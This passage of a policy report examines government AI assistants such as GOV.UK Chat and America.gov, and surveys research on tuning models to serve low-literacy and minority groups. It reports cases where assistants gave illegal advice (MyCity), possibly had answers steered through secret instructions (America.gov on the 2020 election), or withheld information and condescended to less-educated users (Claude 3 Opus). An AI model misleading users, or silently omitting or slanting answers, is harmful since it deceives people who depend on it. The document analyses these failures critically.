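The web pilot was large enough to give a much more precise estimate. A representative group of 10,136 people would include roughly 1,800 who read at Level 1 or below, enough to estimate their results within about two or three percentage points. But GDS would have had to identify those readers and score their answers. It scored 419 conversations by hand, and if 18 percent came from such readers, that would be only about 75 conversations.

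Satisfaction barely changed between 2023 and 2025, although the later system was more accurate than the GPT-3.5 system in the first trial, whose answers sometimes contained made-up information. The samples are too small to rule out a real improvement in satisfaction, and people's expectations may have risen in the meantime. Still, the result fits the argument that users' approval is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct. In 2023, GDS found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

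GDS responded to this risk with warnings and links to the original guidance. In the official record's entry on human review, GDS says that users can see which pages informed an answer and should check them. This works for fluent readers with time to spare, but people who use the assistant because the guidance is too hard to read can't check the answer against it, so the safeguard is weakest for those who depend most on the assistant.

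Neither GDS's reports on the pilots nor the official record gives results by literacy, language or disability. The record lists completed assessments of data protection and security but no equality assessment, though GDS may have carried one out without listing it. The record's entry on how complete and representative the data are reads "N/A", which is reasonable because the entry concerns the web pages the system searches rather than its users. But a public authority has to consider how its service affects different groups, and people outside GDS cannot judge from the published figures how well this service works for each group.

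### Who can reach it

GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026 inside the GOV.UK app, which requires a smartphone. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that users also have to sign in with a government account called One Login and choose to turn the assistant on. The app then had 563,000 registered users, or about 1 percent of British adults. According to the Government Digital Service, about 7,800 people had tried the assistant in the first weeks after its initial release in March, when it had not yet been advertised.

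The government hopes the assistant will reduce telephone calls. Trendall reports that some government call centers take around 100,000 calls a day, and the responsible department estimates that the assistant could handle up to half of them. But someone who phones may not have the app. If callers were no more likely than other adults to have it, only about 500 of those 50,000 calls would come from people who could use the assistant. The number will grow as more people install the app, but an agency that cut its telephone staff before then would leave most callers worse off.

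GDS told readers who asked about this that all the information on GOV.UK remains available through any web browser, and that it planned to explore a web version of the assistant for people without smartphones. The website is an adequate alternative for a good reader with a laptop, but it is less helpful to someone who struggles with long pages, the difficulty the assistant is meant to solve.

A service that was free and worked on any device would still leave some people out. During his successful 2025 campaign for the South Korean presidency, Lee Jae-myung promised every citizen free use of a Korean AI model, in a country of about 52 million people. Free access helps those who can't afford a subscription, but a public service must also make sure they can understand the answers.

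### America.gov and the control of instructions

The White House launched America.gov, an AI assistant for federal services, on September 29, 2026. At the launch, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. The assistant runs on commercial models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and draws on more than 29,000 official sources.

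The American service has fewer barriers to entry than the British one. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, describes a website that anyone can use without an account. It accepts spoken questions in English, Spanish and French, which may help people who find writing difficult, provided the speech recognizer works with their accents. People can also upload an official letter and ask what it means, which is difficult in GOV.UK Chat because it checks for personal data. With either feature, people may still get an answer they can't read.

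Federal agencies' record on accessibility gives some reason for caution. *Federal Accessibility*, a November 2026 report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that agencies were not consistently meeting the technology needs of people with disabilities. The finding covers federal technology in general, and early press reports on America.gov include no results by disability, reading level or language.

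An assistant that relies on official sources will repeat their mistakes. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder, a doctor who reports for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health topics. She reports that it got some right and some wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. In November 2025 one of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, contrary to the scientific consensus. An assistant that summarized that page faithfully would mislead parents, even though it would pass a test of whether its answers follow the guidance.

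On its first day, America.gov told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which Trump disputes. A day later it declined to answer, saying it did not provide political commentary, though it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The news agency AFP reported the change in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) and said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

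The pattern in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) was more confusing. The chatbot refused to answer Lotz that morning but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Rewording the question sometimes changed the response, and by the time the article appeared Lotz was getting answers again. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that there could be innocent reasons. A model may answer a question it classifies as borderline political one time and refuse it the next. Gemini and Grok may also respond to it differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could explain the pattern but added that the assistant's guardrails might be steering it towards what the president or his party wants.

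The episode shows that outsiders could not tell whether the administration had changed the assistant's behavior to serve its own interests, because the instructions are secret. An agency can use the same kind of instruction to shorten answers or to make an assistant avoid a subject. For example, a benefits agency under pressure to save money could tell its assistant not to mention appeals unless someone asks. Every answer could still be accurate, but most users would not know that anything had been left out.

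An agency can make this harder to do unnoticed by publishing the assistant's instructions with a dated list of changes. Outsiders could also ask the assistant the same few hundred questions every week, several times each, to tell a change of policy from random variation. The British record for GOV.UK Chat is a useful start, but it describes the system without including its instructions.

Mistakes and omissions will soon matter more. America.gov now only provides information, but from 2027 it is due to let people complete forms, applications and renewals. Adding Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, will be one of the biggest parts of that phase, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs is already working with the America.gov team on how AI tools use the department's website, Dille reported in November in *VA plans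 further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration* (2026). Someone who misunderstands an answer today can still notice the problem on the application form, but once the assistant helps fill in the form, the misunderstanding may go straight into the claim.

### Lessons from New York, Social Security and an energy supplier

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows that official sources and warnings achieve little without thorough testing. The city launched it in October 2023, on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both illegal in New York. The city kept it online with warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

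The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so MyCity is poor evidence of how often a current assistant would make such errors. It is better evidence about who suffers from them. A waiter whose employer takes the tips, or a tenant turned away by a landlord, may never have used the chatbot, so a survey of its users could have missed them.

The U.S. Social Security Administration started using an AI agent on its national telephone line in 2025. Callers don't need a smartphone or strong reading skills to use a telephone service, which matters because many of them are old or disabled. But agencies often judge such systems by the share of calls that end without a member of staff, which includes both people who got what they needed and people who hung up. An agency could distinguish the two groups by checking whether callers phone again about the same matter within a week or turn up at an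 office.

The British energy supplier Octopus Energy was an early user of language models among utilities. Its chief executive, Greg Jackson, said in May 2023 that emails written with AI satisfied 80 percent of customers, compared with 65 percent for those written by trained staff. If the AI handled simpler questions, such as how to submit a meter reading, that could explain some or all of the 15-point difference. The figures also don't cover customers who prefer to phone, and the averages don't show how vulnerable customers fared.

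In May 2025, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It describes good practice and adds no obligations, but a supplier's existing duties to vulnerable customers still apply when software responds to those customers, regardless of average customer satisfaction.

Energy suppliers are also better placed than GDS to produce results by group. They must keep a Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra support because of age, disability, illness or other circumstances. A supplier could compare how often registered and other customers got a correct answer, asked again or needed a member of staff. Many eligible people are missing from the register, and it does not record literacy, so suppliers would still need to run tests with people who read poorly. But the comparison would cost little, and Ofgem could ask suppliers to publish it.

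### Handing people over to staff

GOV.UK Chat could not transfer users to a person when GDS reported on its pilots. Some testers had wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, and GDS said it was working towards connecting people to the right department's staff within the same chat. In the comments under the launch announcement, one person asked whose photo to attach to a citizenship application, which published guidance can answer. Another could not link an electronic visa to an online account and needed help from a person, because only someone with access to that account could find out why.

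The obvious time to offer a transfer is when the assistant has no answer. If an agency's assistant received 100,000 in-scope questions a month and answered the same share as GOV.UK Chat, it would leave 12,000 unanswered. If half of the people who asked those questions accepted an eight-minute call, the calls would take 800 hours, which is about six full-time staff at 130 phone hours a month each. A large agency could afford that, though the cost would rise if staff had to look up every caller's records.

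This rule would miss the 8,800 questions that got an inaccurate answer, because neither the assistant nor the user detects the error. The agency could also offer help from a person whenever a mistake would be serious, such as when someone may lose a payment or miss a deadline, or when someone asks much the same question twice, which often means that the first answer was unclear. GDS already has what it needs to detect repeated questions. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, it uses a code from each person's sign-in to group their conversations and see how they use the service.

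The same history would let an agency correct answers it has already given. GDS monitors the live service automatically and flags possible problems for staff to review. If staff find that the assistant gave a wrong deadline, they could find everyone who received it and show them a correction in the app. Agencies can rarely do this for advice given by telephone or in a printed leaflet. Correcting answers this way requires the agency to keep people's questions for some time, and GDS keeps them for 12 months.

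For a transfer to help, the staff member should see the conversation, and the person should be able to choose a phone call instead of more typing. The offer of a transfer also has to be easy to notice. A link at the bottom of a long answer will mostly reach people who read to the end. Putting a short offer first would take more staff time but reach more of the people it is for.

Some mistakes can get past every part of the service layer. Suppose the model misreads the claimant's "he be staying with me" as a short visit. The search then finds guidance about visitors, the model summarizes it accurately, and the filter approves an answer that follows the guidance and cites the right page. A clarifying question would prevent the mistake, but the model will ask one only if it detects the ambiguity.

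A benefits agency could make its assistant always ask whether the other person lives there permanently before answering a question about rent. GDS avoids fixes for particular questions because GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of topics and every change has to work across all of them. But an agency that deals mainly with one benefit can write rules for its most common and serious misunderstandings. It can then test those rules with speakers of local dialects and people who read poorly, and consider retraining the model for the errors that remain.

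## Ways to re-tune a model for a whole public

If errors remain after an agency changes the service layer, it can consider changing the model itself. It then needs evidence of what the new population wants or can use, and a training method that does not simply follow the largest group. Researchers have made more progress on training methods than on reaching people who read poorly or stay offline.

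### Who the broader datasets reached

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to some of 21 language models and scored each response on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The American and British samples matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained that the team could only partly correct.

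The match did not extend to education. Only 43 of the 1,500 participants (about 3 percent) had not finished secondary school, while 59 percent had a university degree. All 1,500 worked through the Prolific website, had to be fluent in English and needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who are offline or go online only by phone. But 10 percent of PRISM's participants had no familiarity with language models.

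PRISM is a poor guide to response length. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway the scores. The models often exceeded the limit, but the average response was still only 89 words, so the scores are little help in judging whether someone can use an answer that fills several phone screens. Even within this narrow range, longer responses scored higher.

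Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and relies less on English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A data-labeling platform supplied the raters, who earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on their education and country. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but again not on education.

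The same team commissioned a separate survey of 15,000 people in the five countries, which did match each population on education and region. Each participant had 80 answers to read, four for each of 20 prompts. An education quota can bring in people who left school early, but those who agree to read that much are probably the better readers among them.

The survey gives some support to the view that commercially tuned behavior transfers. In each set of four responses, one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly downloadable Meta model, and the other three expressed different values. Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41 percent of people's preferences, but that analysis excludes every case in which someone picked the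 default. The remaining choices still show wide disagreement, mostly within countries rather than between them. A model tuned to a national average would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### Giving raters a real choice

Raters can only teach a model about differences among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, raters who want a faith-based reply cannot express that preference by choosing among them.

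Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this with everyday requests, only 15 percent of the sets of four contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, averaged across models. When they instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent. For answers that stressed economic and physical security, the share rose from 30 to 53 percent.

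To test whether this affects training, the team tuned two Llama models on PRISM's prompts, with either ordinary or varied candidate answers. Models tuned on the ordinary answers expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals about half the time, no better than chance. Models tuned on the varied answers did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred answers in place of people, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data but doesn't measure what any population wants.

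The same problem should arise with reading level, although the experiment did not test it. If people who read poorly see four long answers with headings, their choices cannot teach a model to write a short one. An agency should have the model vary its candidate answers in length, vocabulary and order, and should check that each one includes every condition in the rule.

### What public input changed

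Neither dataset changed a public product by itself. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could ask people for their views but could not give them power over the models companies deploy. Anthropic and OpenAI have run exercises that came closer to giving people that power, because each company also writes the principles its models follow.

For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a nonprofit partner asked about 1,000 Americans, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), which later reused the results, reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which produced a constitution of 75 clauses. The research model Anthropic trained on this constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the company's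 own principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. People took part through a website, so the exercise missed anyone who was offline.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. That figure partly depends on the model used for the ranking, which had already been trained on human preference data.

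OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more targeted political content, though many participants wanted it, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its proposals reflected what they meant. Its prompts were also about contested values, so the exercise was unlikely to reveal that some people cannot follow a correct answer about rent.

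The participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good response, such as warning a manager about the legal risks of refusing to hire women. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested how well these criteria predicted people's rankings of new responses. A little over 60 percent of the time, an individual preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs, so they predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's.

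Written criteria would suit a public agency because caseworkers can read them and check them against the law. But the shorter version of this dataset keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen mainly by average rating, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects dominant views. If only people who read poorly asked for the required action to come first, the shorter version could drop that criterion. An agency should keep these readers' criteria separate until it has tested them.

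All these exercises required people to read and compare text on a screen. To include people who find that difficult, an agency could have staff sit with each person, show one answer at a time and ask what the person would do next. This would produce fewer judgments per hour, but they would come from people who are mostly missing from the larger datasets.

### Reweighting the raters

An agency that already has preference data can correct an unbalanced mix of raters by giving some judgments more weight. In the earlier two-group example, group A made up 80 percent of the raters but 40 percent of the public, and group B made up the rest of each. The weight for each group is its share of the public divided by its share of the raters:

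Group A: 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5

Group B: 0.60 / 0.20 = 3

With 100 raters, the weighted share who prefer the long answer, X, is then:

(80 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 20 × 3 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.46

This matches the public's true figure, whereas the unweighted data gave 62 percent. But 20 people now supply 60 percent of the result, which makes it less precise. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

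100² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 10,000 / 200 = 50

The 100 raters therefore provide about as much information as 50 representative ones. For a single pair of answers, that leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether 46 percent is really a minority. About 1,200 raters with the same mix would be enough to tell.

Reweighting takes almost no work if the agency knows which group each rater belongs to. It cannot help a group with no raters, because there are no judgments to weight, and it is risky when a group has very few. If 18 percent of the public read at Level 1 or below but only 2 percent of raters do, each of those raters would get a weight of 9. In a sample of 1,000, 20 people would then stand in for nearly a fifth of the public, and they may read more confidently than the people they represent.

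A correct average doesn't protect a minority either. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings from their American sample to simulate 100 people choosing one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the chosen models tended to get higher average ratings from the whole population than when the 100 were representative, but participants who were not white fared worse.

### Drawing a representative panel

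Governments sometimes choose the members of a citizens' assembly by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. Sana and colleagues applied this method to existing preference data. Their algorithm drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM raters, with quotas based on American adults for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Only 56 of the 145 came from PRISM's American study. A larger panel could not have met the quotas, so about nine tenths of the raters were left out, even though the pool was fairly diverse.

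The team tuned three small Llama models, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model only on the panel's judgments and another on every rater's judgments, weighted by each rater's chance of being selected for a panel. GPT-5.2 then judged how well the models answered 3,000 questions based on the 75 clauses from Collective Constitutional AI.

For the largest model, the panel version beat the version trained in the ordinary way on all the raters 61.8 percent of the time. The weighted version beat it 52.0 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 50.6 to 53.4), so the weighted version's improvement is probably real but very small. Both advantages grew with model size.

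The 12-point advantage is hard to attribute to a representative mix of people, because the weighted version gained only 2 points. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if representation had produced the advantage, the weighted version should have gained more.

Repetition may explain some of the difference. The panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 for the full pool, but every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel version went through its data about 20 times and the ordinary version twice. The team then shortened the panel version's training until both models had changed by about the same amount. The panel version still came first, but it had trained on each comparison about 12 times. The experiment did not include a random panel of 145, which would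 have been a better control.

The 2-point gain is a better estimate of what representative weights add to existing data, but part of it may come from the fact that the weighted version also stopped prolific raters from counting more than others. The judge assessed agreement with general principles, so the experiment does not show whether either method would make answers easier for poor readers to use.

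### Protecting the worst-served group

Max-min training aims to make the result for the worst-served group as good as possible, instead of improving the average. In the two-group example, suppose the model gives the long answer X with probability p and the short answer Y the rest of the time. The chance that people get the answer they prefer is:

Group A: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Group B: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

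Raising p helps group A and hurts group B, so the worse-off group does best when both groups do equally well, at p = 0.5. The table compares this mixture with the alternatives.

| What the model gives | Group A | Group B | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 70% | 30% | 46% |
| Always Y | 30% | 70% | 54% |
| X and Y equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| X to group A, Y to group B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

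The even mixture raises the worst result from 30 to 50 percent, but its average is 4 points below the best that a single answer achieves. It would also make for a strange service, because the same benefits claimant might get three sentences one day and several screens the next. A third answer, such as a short one with optional details below it, could do better. If it suited 65 percent of each group, both ordinary and max-min training would favor it. Writing better candidate answers may therefore help the worst-served group more than changing the training objective.

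Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. The method trains a separate reward model for each group, then tunes the assistant to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. They tested it on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and on a 7-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the smaller experiment, which used movie reviews, in *SharedRep-RLHF* and found a serious weakness. In a simulated population where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones, the method brought the minority close to parity only once it made up about 20 percent of the raters. By comparison, people who had not finished secondary school made up about 3 percent of PRISM.

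The method works poorly for small groups because each reward model is trained only on its own group's data. A model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplied 500 of 10,000 comparisons, its model's error would be about 4.5 times as large as if the model were trained on all of them.

Mukherjee and colleagues' method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses data from every group to help model the small ones. It learns features that all the groups value, such as accuracy, from the whole dataset, and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how much weight that group puts on each feature. In tests on movie reviews, mathematical reasoning and short dialogues, it improved on MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 percent in win rate. The method is promising for a benefits agency, since poor readers and fluent readers probably agree about most of what makes an answer good.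 But it still needs some judgments from the smaller group to learn where they differ.

Group robust preference optimization, which Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses no separate reward models. It adapts direct preference optimization to give more weight, as training goes on, to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. The experiments used Gemma 2B, which is also a small model, and survey questions on which countries disagree.

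A group can be hard to predict because its members disagree, even if the model serves it well. If they split 50–50 on a pair of answers, the average penalty under the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fall below 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90–10. A method that gives more weight to the group with the largest penalty may therefore keep adding weight to an evenly divided group, even though further training could not improve the predictions.

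Reward-based methods have a related problem because rewards have no absolute meaning, so someone has to choose a common zero before comparing the groups. Under their assumptions, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible answers. That might be a group with mild preferences rather than one that cannot use the service.

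An agency can avoid both problems if it defines the worst-served group by a measurable outcome, such as the share of people who can correctly say what to do next. It could then train several versions of a model with any of these methods and choose the one with the best result for that group. No published test of these methods has used this measure with people who read poorly.

### Adapting to the user or letting the user choose

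The last row of the table shows how much adaptation could help. A model that gives X to everyone in group A and Y to everyone in group B reaches 70 percent for both, which no single answer or mixture of the two can do. But the model has to know which group a person belongs to. If it guesses correctly with probability q, the chance that a person gets the preferred answer is 0.3 + 0.4q. At 80 percent accuracy, that chance is 62 percent. Below 60 percent accuracy, adaptation does worse than giving everyone Y.

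Guessing also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A model that infers from a person's spelling that they had little schooling might shorten its answer, but it might also withhold information or become condescending, as Claude 3 Opus sometimes did with users described as less educated. People would not know what the model had inferred about them, so they could not correct it. Even if the model always guessed the group correctly, it would be wrong about 30 percent of the group's members.

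Instead of guessing what kind of answer people want, an assistant can let them choose, with buttons for a shorter answer, more detail, another language or a spoken version. This fits Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's finding that people often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked. A comparison between two answers cannot record that distinction.

When users can switch between answers, the people who most need a different answer may be the least likely to find the button. Suppose 60 percent of the people in group A who get the wrong answer for them switch to the other one, but only 10 percent of those in group B do. The results then depend heavily on which answer is the default.

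| Default answer | Group A ends up with its preference | Group B ends up with its preference |
|---|---|---|
| X (long) | 88% | 37% |
| Y (short) | 72% | 73% |

With Y as the default, both groups do slightly better than they would if the model adapted perfectly to each group, and the model doesn't have to infer anything about users. The switching rates are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever one group is much less likely to change a setting. The default should suit the people least able to change it, which for a benefits agency means a short, complete answer in plain words, with more detail one tap away.

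Some adaptation is still worthwhile when the person has plainly supplied the information. An assistant should reply in Spanish to a question written in Spanish, and it can remember that someone asked for short answers last time. The agency should tell people what the assistant has stored and let them change it.

### Who can re-tune a model and what it costs

Only the developer can directly change a closed commercial model, because customers never receive its parameters. Some developers sell a hosted service that fine-tunes certain models on example answers or comparisons the customer uploads. The developer decides which models and training methods to offer, so an agency may not be able to use max-min training even if it has the right data.

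An agency that wants full control can download and re-tune an open model, but it then has to run the model and take over more of the safety testing. As a compromise, it can leave the commercial model unchanged and tune a small open model to rewrite the answers in plain language. This would limit how much the agency has to maintain, but each rewrite would need checking because it could omit a condition in the original answer. A large public customer can also press the developer to change the model for everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes investing in ways for the public to give feedback, but an agency cannot plan a service around changes that a supplier might make.

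Computing is the cheap part for open models of moderate size. Zhang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 16 graphics processors for example answers and 32 for direct preference optimization, with each run taking one to four hours. At most, that is:

16 × 4 + 32 × 4 = 192 processor-hours

At an assumed price of $3 an hour, this comes to $576. A usable model may take many runs. In one run, the tuned model began to produce counting sequences or repeat itself endlessly, and the team had to strengthen the penalty on drift from the starting model to fix it.

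Paying participants costs more than computing. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so 1,500 participants would have earned about £15,750, before fees and researchers' time. If an agency paid 500 people who read poorly $40 each to spend an hour with a member of staff, the payments would come to $20,000, about 35 times the cost of the computing above. Finding the participants and paying the staff could easily cost more than those payments.

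It is uncertain how many judgments an agency needs, but experiments by Christian and colleagues and by Kou and colleagues suggest that the number could be large. Starting with example answers may take less work when the goal is plain language, because a few skilled writers and caseworkers can produce several hundred good ones and check each against the rules. The agency can then use its limited time with people who struggle to read for testing.

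### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppliers replace models often, and GOV.UK Chat moved from GPT-3.5 to Claude within about two years. Re-tuning changes the parameters of one model, so an agency has to repeat it for each new model. An agency that runs an open model can keep the old version, but it then misses accuracy improvements that might help the worst-served group more than the tuning did.

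The comparisons can still be used with a new model, but they lose some of their value. They record choices between answers that older models wrote, and a new model may make different mistakes. Kirk and colleagues note that several newer models appeared soon after they collected PRISM. Christian and colleagues found that the same data can also have different effects on different starting models, so an agency cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

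An agency can reuse its tests with any model until the rule they cover changes. A test might include a question about whether a brother's move affects rent support, a list of the conditions a correct answer must include, and a way to check what the reader understood. The agency should own these materials and keep them out of the supplier's training data, since a model trained on the test questions will score too well. Its contract should also require notice before the model changes and a period when both versions are available, so that staff can run the tests on each group before switching.

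This favors remedies that depend least on one model's parameters. If an instruction works nearly as well as re-tuning, the agency can move it to the next model in an afternoon, though it must still test the result.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

The table lists the cheapest remedy for each kind of gap that has at least some evidence behind it.

| Gap | Cheapest remedy to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
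| The speech recognizer mishears an accent | Compare products on local callers, then train one on local recordings | Good for choosing carefully, since products differed widely. After training on Jamaican Patois, a smaller Whisper model made far fewer errors than the untrained large one. |
| The model misreads dialect | Use a model that reasons before it answers | Moderate. The gap was smaller in o1 than in GPT-4o, but tests on public-service questions are missing. |
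| Facts about the user change the answer | Withhold personal details that the rule does not need | Moderate. Claude 3 Opus was more accurate with no biography than with that of a less educated foreigner, but newer models need testing. |
| Answers are too hard to read | Make short, complete answers the default, then train on plain examples if instructions fall short | Limited. Training brought answers closer to a requested school grade, but nobody tested them on adults who read poorly. |
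| The model is weak in a minority language | Add example answers in that language, or choose another model | Moderate. Models tuned on more languages did better, though they also differed in other ways. |
| Raters never see an answer that suits them | Ask the model for deliberately different candidates | Good for values, from Zhang and colleagues, but untested for reading level. |
| A group has too few raters | Reweight if the group has enough raters, and recruit more if it does not | The arithmetic is sound, but Sana and colleagues found only a 2-point gain from weighting. |
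| The majority outvotes a small group | Measure that group separately, and use shared-representation training if the gap remains | Limited. Mukherjee and colleagues improved results for small groups, but not in a public service. |
| A person cannot or will not use the assistant | Keep a staffed telephone line or office | Strong, because no change to the model can reach someone who does not use it. |

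When a service has several of these gaps, the agency should fix speech recognition and comprehension before it collects ratings. If the recognizer mistranscribes "he's a student" and the assistant gives the wrong amount, the caller will rate the answer badly. Training on that rating would penalize the model for the recognizer's error.
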